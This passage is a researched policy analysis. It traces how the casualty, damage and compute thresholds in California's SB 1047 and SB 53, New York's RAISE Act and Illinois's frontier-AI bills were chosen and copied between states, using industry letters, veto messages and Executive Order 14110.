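| 2 August | Andreessen Horowitz | Coverage thresholds, perjury and shutdown rules burden startups | Company officers would have to swear to the "magnitude" of possible harms |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Regulate frontier models federally | Federal agencies should handle CBRN risks |
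| 21 August | Anthropic | Remaining concerns about audits and court orders before any harm | None |
| August | NetChoice and others | Veto the bill | The harms are theoretical |
| 6 September | CalChamber and others | Veto the bill | The definition covers automated phishing campaigns |

CalChamber's complaint about phishing comes closest to challenging the size of the required harm. Its coalition thought it absurd to group phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or money, with weapons of mass destruction. CalChamber didn't mention that under the final text, a phishing campaign could be a critical harm only if it caused mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something of comparable severity. In May, the coalition had similarly illustrated "hazardous capability" with weapons and threats of "comparable severity" and left out the two clauses that contained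 dollar amounts. If its members had thought $500 million was too low, they would have had a good reason to mention it.

NetChoice and its allies quoted the weapons clause, including the words "mass casualties", and objected that nobody had ever used a foundation model to cause such an event. That objection would apply equally to a figure of 20 deaths or 20,000. OpenAI argued that CBRN risks were a national security matter and that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them. This argument didn't depend on the number of deaths either.

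Andreessen Horowitz did attack "arbitrary and shifting" thresholds, a phrase that someone could easily take to include the $500 million. The firm meant the $100 million training cost and the 3 × 10^25 operations that made a modified model a new covered model. It counted at least three models above the second threshold, up from none 16 months earlier, and cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing 4.1 times a year. At that rate, the time for training runs to grow from 3 × 10^25 operations to 10^26 is:

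log(10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25)) ÷ log(4.1) ≈ 0.85 years

That is about ten months. A fixed computing threshold would therefore have covered more companies every year, including some that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in. Raising the harm figure would not have exempted any of them from the bill, which is probably much of the reason the industry showed little interest in it. Companies may also have been reluctant to ask in writing for a higher casualty figure because they would have had to explain why the deaths below it mattered less.

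In its section on vague language, Andreessen Horowitz criticized the bill's definition of "artificial intelligence" and the phrase "reasonable assurance", but not the undefined "mass casualties". It also noted the difficulty of forecasting harm, which the Future of Life Institute had raised in the spring. Company officers would have had to certify the nature and magnitude of possible critical harms under penalty of perjury. The firm thought such estimates were too imprecise to swear to and suggested reconsidering the certification. By late August, according to Fortune (2024), the bill had a civil penalty for lying to the government instead of a criminal one. Officers no longer risked a perjury charge over their forecasts, but developers would still have had to forecast whether a harm might reach $500 million.

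Meta, Microsoft and Google also sent lawmakers lengthy letters, as Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes passages from Meta's letter that object to safety tests with no agreed benchmarks and to obligations Meta thought unrealistic for open-source developers. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes a further warning about states making inconsistent rules. All of these quoted objections concern duties and coverage.

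### What Anthropic's requests changed

Anthropic mentioned the harm figure only in a parenthesis in its July letter. The company wanted a new clause for cases where a catastrophic event had happened, and noted that such an event "continues to be defined as mass casualties or more than $500M in damage". Anthropic was evidently describing the existing definition, a little loosely, rather than proposing a new one.

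Anthropic's plan would have made the figure more important. It wanted the state mostly to wait for harm to occur rather than rely on developers' forecasts. A developer would be more likely to share liability for a catastrophe if a defect in its safety plan had contributed to it. A court would then have compared the figure with the actual harm, so a cyberattack that cost $480 million could have been treated differently from one that cost $520 million. A company proposing this had a reason to ask for a higher figure, but Anthropic was content with $500 million.

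The company asked for other numbers and got some of them:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | What legislators did |
|---|---|
| A modified model counts as new only if the modification costs $10 million, or 10 percent of the original model's cost if that is more | Added a minimum of $10 million in August 2024 |
| Developers get 15 days, instead of 72 hours, to report safety incidents | Kept 72 hours in SB 1047; SB 53 allows 15 days in most cases |
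| Remove the catch-all from the definition of critical harm | Kept it in SB 1047; SB 53 has none |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from the definition | Did not add this to SB 1047; SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government |

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said publicly that the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. The 2025 changes are weaker evidence of influence, because other people may have wanted them too, and Wiener had a year to reconsider. Still, for both the $10 million and the 15 days, a company requested the number in a dated letter and the same number later appeared in a bill. The letters contain no comparable request for $1 billion, 100 people or 50 people.

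Removing the catch-all made the harm figure a strict cutoff without changing the amount. This may be Anthropic's largest effect on this part of the law.

Some requests do not appear in these letters. OpenAI thanked Wiener for several months of engagement by his staff, and a company could have suggested $1 billion during those conversations. But CalChamber had little reason to hide a request for that figure. In February 2025, the month Wiener put $1 billion into SB 53, CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the "major concerns" that SB 1047 had left unaddressed. It named liability, open source, the effect on the wider AI industry, full shutdowns and cloud computing. The list ends with "and more", so it may be incomplete, but a business group that had spent 2024 trying to raise the damage figure would probably have included it.

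### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024) objected to how SB 1047 chose the models it covered. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, took part in critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and for holding large models to strict standards even for "the most basic functions". He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

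In his message, Newsom refers to "catastrophic harm" and agrees with Wiener that California cannot wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting. He does not mention "mass casualties", "critical harm" or the $500 million figure, and he does not say that the bill dealt with harms that were too small. If anything, he wanted more attention to ordinary uses of AI, and he pointed to bills he had signed that month on specific, known risks.

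CalChamber had made a similar argument about coverage three weeks earlier, writing that the bill was both too broad and too narrow because it equated a model's size with its risk. Newsom's veto message includes that point, though he may have arrived at it independently, since other critics had made it for months. The message does not include the coalition's objection that the definition of critical harm reached as far as phishing, which was the only objection in the coalition's letter about the size or kind of harm.

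Newsom objected that SB 1047 left out small models that could be dangerous and covered large ones even when they were used for harmless tasks. The bill would not have covered a small biology model that cost $5 million to train, even if the model could help someone release a pathogen. It would have covered a very large model that a company used only to summarize emails. Raising the dollar figure for catastrophic harm from $500 million to $1 billion would not have changed either result, so the fact that Wiener doubled it five months after the veto does not show that the veto caused the increase.

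SB 53 did not fully meet those objections either, since it still bases coverage on computing power and revenue, regardless of whether a model is used in a hospital or a call center. Newsom could accept this more easily in a law about disclosure than in one that banned risky releases. But Wiener kept a feature that Newsom had criticized at length, so it would be odd if the same message had led him to change a number that Newsom never mentioned.

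An indirect effect is more plausible. After the veto, Wiener started again with a short whistleblower bill, and he may have wanted every part of it to look cautious, including the damage figure. That could explain why he raised the figure, but not why he chose $1 billion. It also fits badly with the later cut from 100 people to 50, although Wiener may have been less worried by July 2025, when the bill had support in both houses.

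The RAISE Act also contained the $1 billion figure when Bores published it in March 2025. He had begun circulating drafts at least a month before the veto, so if those drafts already included the figure, it cannot have come from the veto. If he added it in early 2025, he could have taken it from SB 53.

### The working group and the companies in 2025

Newsom's veto led to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose final report came out in June 2025. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". But the report cannot be the source of two of the new figures, because Wiener's bill already included more than 100 people and more than $1 billion on 27 February, nearly four months before the report.

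The figure changed to 50 about a month after the report. But the rewritten bill of 8 July still had 100, and that rewrite would have been the natural time to adopt 50 if the working group had recommended it.

Committee staff connected parts of the bill to the group's work when they could, as they had with its advice on marginal risk. When California State Assembly staff listed the amendments of 16 July, they wrote that yearly audits would implement the group's recommendation to use third-party assessments, but they did not credit the group with lowering the figure to 50. A recommendation from the governor's own experts would have been the best available defense of the lower figure, so staff had strong reason to cite one if it existed.

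Pressure from opponents doesn't explain the change either. By September, the California State Assembly staff had listed several amendments made "to address opposition concerns", such as dropping the audits and excluding foundation models below the computing threshold. Each of these amendments reduced the number of companies with duties or made the duties lighter. Halving the casualty figure, weeks before those concessions, instead broadened the bill to cover less deadly incidents.

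The request for 50 therefore seems more likely to have come from someone who wanted a stricter law, such as a sponsor, a committee member or Wiener himself. The opponents apparently did not care enough to reverse the change in September, when they were winning on many other points. Anthropic backed SB 53 despite the lower figure, and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

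### How Hochul brought California's text to New York

Hochul had a strong position in the negotiations over the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* recalls that New York's legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, and that Hochul waited until 22 December to request the bill and then vetoed it. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025, and its sponsors were still negotiating with her that December. They had to consider that they might end the year with no law.

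Hochul first proposed California's text, and legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got* (2025), a reprint of City & State's report. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise described the outcome as "essentially matching" California's existing rules.

In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, Hochul wrote that the bill as drafted would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Her objection fits the original bill's ban on releases that created an "unreasonable risk", but not its casualty figure, because "one hundred or more people" is as specific as "more than 50". She had agreed with the legislature on clarifications, including a duty to publish AI frameworks with standardized criteria.

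Supporters of the rewrite praised its consistency with California's law. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" for companies that operate in several states. Hochul may have had another reason to match California. Axios noted that a week before she signed, President Trump had issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, and two large states with the same rules are harder to portray as a patchwork. Both arguments support matching California's figure, whatever it was.

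### Two explanations for New York's change to 50

New York's officials may have decided that an attack with 60 victims is serious enough for a law on catastrophic risk, or they may have adopted California's definition, including its threshold of 50, for other reasons.

The first explanation has some merit. The legislators did not simply accept Hochul's text, so they must have read it closely, and they could have asked to restore 100. Bores, who had called 100 deaths part of a compromise, may well have been pleased to see 50 in the governor's draft. California's law had the stricter casualty figure, though it was the weaker law overall, as reporters said.

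But someone can be pleased with a number without having chosen it, and the rest of the evidence favors the second explanation. New York replaced its whole definition instead of changing only the number. It is hard to believe that its officials independently reconsidered how serious a catastrophe must be and reached the same answers as California on casualties, single incidents and share prices.

New York departed from California's text on provisions where the negotiators evidently had views of their own, such as the 72-hour reporting deadline and the new state office, but they left the harm figure as California had written it.

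The direction of the change also supports this conclusion. Hochul wanted a lighter law, and most of her changes made it lighter, but lowering the figure brought more harms within the definition. She had no obvious reason to do that unless the lower figure was already in a text she wanted for its other features.

Letters in New York's bill jacket could still change this conclusion. For example, a hospital association might have written to Hochul in the autumn of 2025 to argue that 100 victims was too many. The jacket is less likely to show how Bores arrived at 100, since he chose that figure before he published the bill.

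## Whether the figures were borrowed from earlier definitions

Legislative drafters copy a lot from existing texts, so an older definition with the same numbers could explain a harm figure that nobody explained in public. Matching wording is better evidence of copying than matching round numbers, but it doesn't show who copied from whom, or whether both copied from a third text. An older text is therefore a likely source only if it has the same number and similar wording, and a document such as a committee analysis connects it to the bill.

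SB 1047's computing threshold passes this test, as does the 50-person figure that the New York and Illinois laws took from California. None of the older definitions below passes it as a source for California's own harm figures.

### The computing threshold and the federal order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 100 days before Wiener introduced SB 1047. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to report to the federal government on their most powerful models. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other criteria, the reporting rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

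SB 1047 used the same number and phrase as the order. It also copied most of the order's definition of a large computing cluster, which describes machines "transitively connected" by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and capable of 10^20 operations per second. Two drafters are unlikely to have written that description independently. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee documented the link when they wrote that the bill used the same threshold as the order's reporting requirements.

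Wiener's own explanation of 10^26, which the committee printed just before that remark, was based on the size of existing models and didn't mention the order. The same reasoning would have supported 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 about as well. A sponsor can defend a borrowed number well, so even if Wiener had defended $500 million in detail, he might not have shown where it came from.

SB 1047's drafters left out the order's much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Including one would have partly answered Newsom's later complaint that the bill ignored small, specialized models.

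The order also describes some harms similar to those in the bills. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a "serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Its examples are helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. SB 1047 covered the weapons and the cyberattacks, and SB 53 added a clause on evading control.

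But neither the definitions nor the reporting rules in the order set a number of deaths or dollars for the harm. SB 1047's 10^26 figure came from the federal government, but its $500 million figure must have come from somewhere else. Perhaps the drafters wanted a figure because the bill did more than require reports. A company can report on a model even if nobody is sure what "serious" means, but a ban on releasing the model needs a clearer limit. That would explain why the bill had a dollar figure, but not why it was $500 million.

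The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's 2026 law still use its computing threshold of 10^26.

### Older definitions of a disaster

The federal Investigative Assistance for Violent Crimes Act of 2012, which allows federal agents to help local police with "mass killings", defines them as three or more killings in a single incident. SB 53 also requires a "single incident", but its casualty figure is at least 51 people killed or seriously injured.

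The main federal criminal statute on weapons of mass destruction has no casualty figure. It defines the weapons by how they work, for example through poison, disease or radiation, so a nerve-gas device counts even if it hurts nobody. SB 1047's weapons clause listed much the same kinds of weapon but also required mass casualties, and that requirement could not have come from the federal statute.

Emergency responders also use the term "mass casualty", generally for an event with more patients than local services can handle. A bus crash might qualify in a small mountain town but not in Los Angeles. That definition is sensible for deciding how many ambulances to send, but an AI developer can't know in advance where an attack will happen or how many hospital beds will be free. If SB 1047's drafters had this usage in mind, it would explain why they gave no number, but it would also have made the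 phrase even harder for developers to apply.

Terrorism insurance is a more promising source for the dollar figures because the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 uses dollar thresholds. Under that act, the Treasury can certify an attack only if insurance losses exceed $5 million. Since 2020, the federal government has shared the cost only if insured losses from certified attacks in a year exceed $200 million. None of the three bills uses either amount as its harm figure. The comparison is also imperfect because the act counts only insured losses, while the bills also count uninsured damage.

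Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own descriptions of catastrophe before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Anthropic's September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company promises as its models become more capable, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. OpenAI's December 2023 Preparedness Framework, a similar policy, also referred to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but only to "many" people killed or severely harmed. OpenAI's April 2025 revision kept the dollar figure and specified thousands of people killed or gravely injured.

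If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the companies' figure was at least 400 times SB 1047's $500 million and 200 times SB 53's $1 billion. A law that copied it would have been far narrower. Anthropic's own policy described much larger disasters, but the company didn't ask Wiener to raise the $500 million when it sent him its other requests.

The companies may have influenced the form of SB 53's definition more than the size of its figures. Anthropic's policy measured a catastrophe in deaths or dollars, whatever the cause. SB 53 likewise applied one pair of figures to every danger on its list, unlike SB 1047. That July, SB 53 also changed its term from "critical risk" to "catastrophic risk", which both companies already used. But the phrase is common and one pair of figures is easier to write, so both similarities could have arisen without borrowing.

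| Earlier text | Date | Figure | Result as a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, computing threshold | October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations | Passes for SB 1047's computing threshold |
| Executive Order 14110, description of harm | October 2023 | "Serious risk", with no number | Similar dangers, but no harm figure to copy |
| Federal definition of mass killings | 2012 | Three or more killed in a single incident | Fails on the number |
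| Federal statute on weapons of mass destruction | In force before SB 1047 | None | No harm figure to copy |
| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | 2002; $200 million since 2020 | $5 million to certify an attack; $200 million for federal payments | Fails on the numbers |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Fails on the numbers; similar form |
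| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Many people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Fails on the numbers; similar form |
| OpenAI's revised framework | April 2025 | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Fails on the numbers, and too late for the $1 billion |

The $500 million figure could still turn up in a model bill or policy paper from 2023, or in the private notes of the people who drafted SB 1047. Either way, a large developer can't satisfy SB 53 by planning only for disasters as large as those in the early company policies, because the law requires its published framework to cover risks to as few as 51 people.

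### Where 100 people and $1 billion first appeared

The pair of figures that the California and New York bills shared in early 2025 appeared first in an Illinois bill, HB 3506. Representative Daniel Didech filed it on 7 February 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025). Twenty days later, Wiener put the same figures into SB 53. The New York State Senate's copy of the RAISE Act as Bores introduced it is dated 26 days after Didech's filing.

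Didech's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), defines a "critical risk" as a foreseeable and "non-trivial" risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause more than $1 billion "in damage to rights in money or property". The bill lists the same four dangers as the February text of SB 53.

Didech's bill and the February text of SB 53 also make the same mistake in their definitions of an employee, where both keep a stray phrase from SB 1047 about "critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives". Two drafters working separately would be very unlikely to leave the same phrase in the same place.

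The Illinois and California texts are related, and both descend from SB 1047, but this doesn't prove that Wiener copied Didech. The drafters may both have used an unpublished rewrite of SB 1047, perhaps by a group working with legislators in several states. Illinois's first version had "non-trivial" where California's had "material". On 18 March Didech filed an amendment, reproduced by the Illinois General Assembly, that changed the Illinois wording to "material". This fits the shared-draft explanation, since he may have filed an older version of the draft and then updated it, but he may instead have read SB 53 and preferred its word.

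Under either explanation, the dollar figure doubled within five months of 3 September 2024, when California's legislature enrolled SB 1047 with $500 million. Didech filed the Illinois bill with $1 billion at the end of that period, so Wiener was not the first legislator to publish the higher figure.

Didech's bill opens with legislative findings that future AI could help create weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons, and that models might cause "serious harm with limited human intervention". The findings don't say how many people such weapons might hurt or explain why the bill's threshold starts at 100. The committee that heard the bill approved it 7 to 4 on 20 March, but it went back to the Rules Committee on 11 April and did not become law.

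The RAISE Act shares wording with SB 1047, but its figures can't have come from that bill, which specified no number of people and a dollar amount half as large. Both bills use the terms "critical harm" and "caused or materially enabled", and both put "at least" before the dollar amount. When Bores introduced the RAISE Act, MultiState described it as "inspired by" Wiener's SB 1047.

The Illinois and California bills are better matches for those figures. All three texts refer to "rights in money or property". The New York and Illinois bills also have related rules for harm caused by an "intervening human actor", such as a terrorist who uses a model. Illinois counted the harm only if the developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely. The RAISE Act as passed required more, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The developer's activities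 had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the actor's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities.

The filing dates may not show which text was written first, because Bores had been circulating drafts since the summer of 2024. If the version he sent to AI companies around December already contained the figure of 100, which he called part of a compromise, the New York text is older than the Illinois one. The Illinois and California drafts could then have adopted a figure that Bores settled on during talks with companies, without any account of how it was chosen. This would fit the evidence well, but it depends on a December draft that Bores did not publish, and it would not explain the small differences between "one hundred or more" and "more than 100".

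### How 50 people and $1 billion spread

None of the older definitions above uses the figure 50, and none of the three bills did until a California committee amendment in July 2025. New York later adopted it with the rest of California's definition, and Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois had modeled its law on those states' bills. The Illinois definition passes the test for borrowing as clearly as the computing threshold does, because it has the same numbers, the same wording and a reported link.

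The drafters of the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, evidently worked from the text of a law rather than a summary. The bill says "more than 50 people" and "more than $1,000,000,000", details that summaries tend to get wrong. Gluck writes "50+" for California's figure, which is slightly wrong because exactly 50 victims don't count, and calls California's threshold "higher" than New York's 100 when it was lower. Capitol News Illinois gave the damage figure in the new Illinois law as $1 million instead of $1 billion.

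Other Illinois bills had used both sets of figures:

| Illinois bill | Defined term | People killed or seriously injured | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 3506 (2025) | Critical risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| SB 3444 (2026) | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| SB 3261 (2026) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| HB 4705 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
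| SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

The Illinois General Assembly's texts of SB 3261 and HB 4705 closely follow California's definition. The definition in its text of SB 3444 is instead close to the one in the RAISE Act as first passed, including the figure of 100 and the phrase "caused or materially enabled". According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported SB 3261, while OpenAI supported SB 3444.

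In SB 3444 the harm figure had the opposite effect from its effect in the other bills. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, the bill would shield a developer from liability for a critical harm if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Suppose a careless developer's model caused an autonomous industrial accident that killed 60 people and did little property damage. The shield could have applied if the accident had killed 600 people, but the developer would have had no protection under this bill for 60 deaths, which were too few to be a critical harm.

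Lowering SB 3444's figure to 50 would therefore have protected developers in more cases. A company drafting the definition purely in its own interest would have had reason to choose 50, so the 100 seems more likely to have been carried over from New York's text than chosen deliberately. Experts told Fortune in April 2026 that the bill was unlikely to pass, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May.

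The arguments for Illinois's SB 315 were no more specific about the number than those made earlier in California and New York. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, its Senate sponsor, told the Illinois Senate Democrats that the state should put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", which is a reason to act early whatever the figure. Illinois did add its own requirements elsewhere in the bill, including independent audits, which neither California's law nor New York's contains.

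Lawmakers had decent reasons to copy the definition without reconsidering it. Iwry, a commentator, told CNHI that the bill would "build on approaches that lawmakers believed were politically achievable". A company also has less work if it can use one risk assessment in three states. Capitol News Illinois reported lawmakers' estimate that those states represent about 40 percent of the American AI market, and called the result a de facto national standard.

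Uniformity was a reason for Illinois and New York to use whatever number California already had. Because both states took the figure from California, the three laws shouldn't be counted as three separate judgments that a catastrophe begins at 51 victims. As more states copy the figure, it will look more like a settled standard, and a drafter in a fourth state might reasonably assume that somebody had worked it out.

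The federal government set its coverage threshold differently in 2026. Executive Order 14409 creates a voluntary system for government access to "covered frontier models". According to the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides, in consultation with other officials, when a model belongs in that category.
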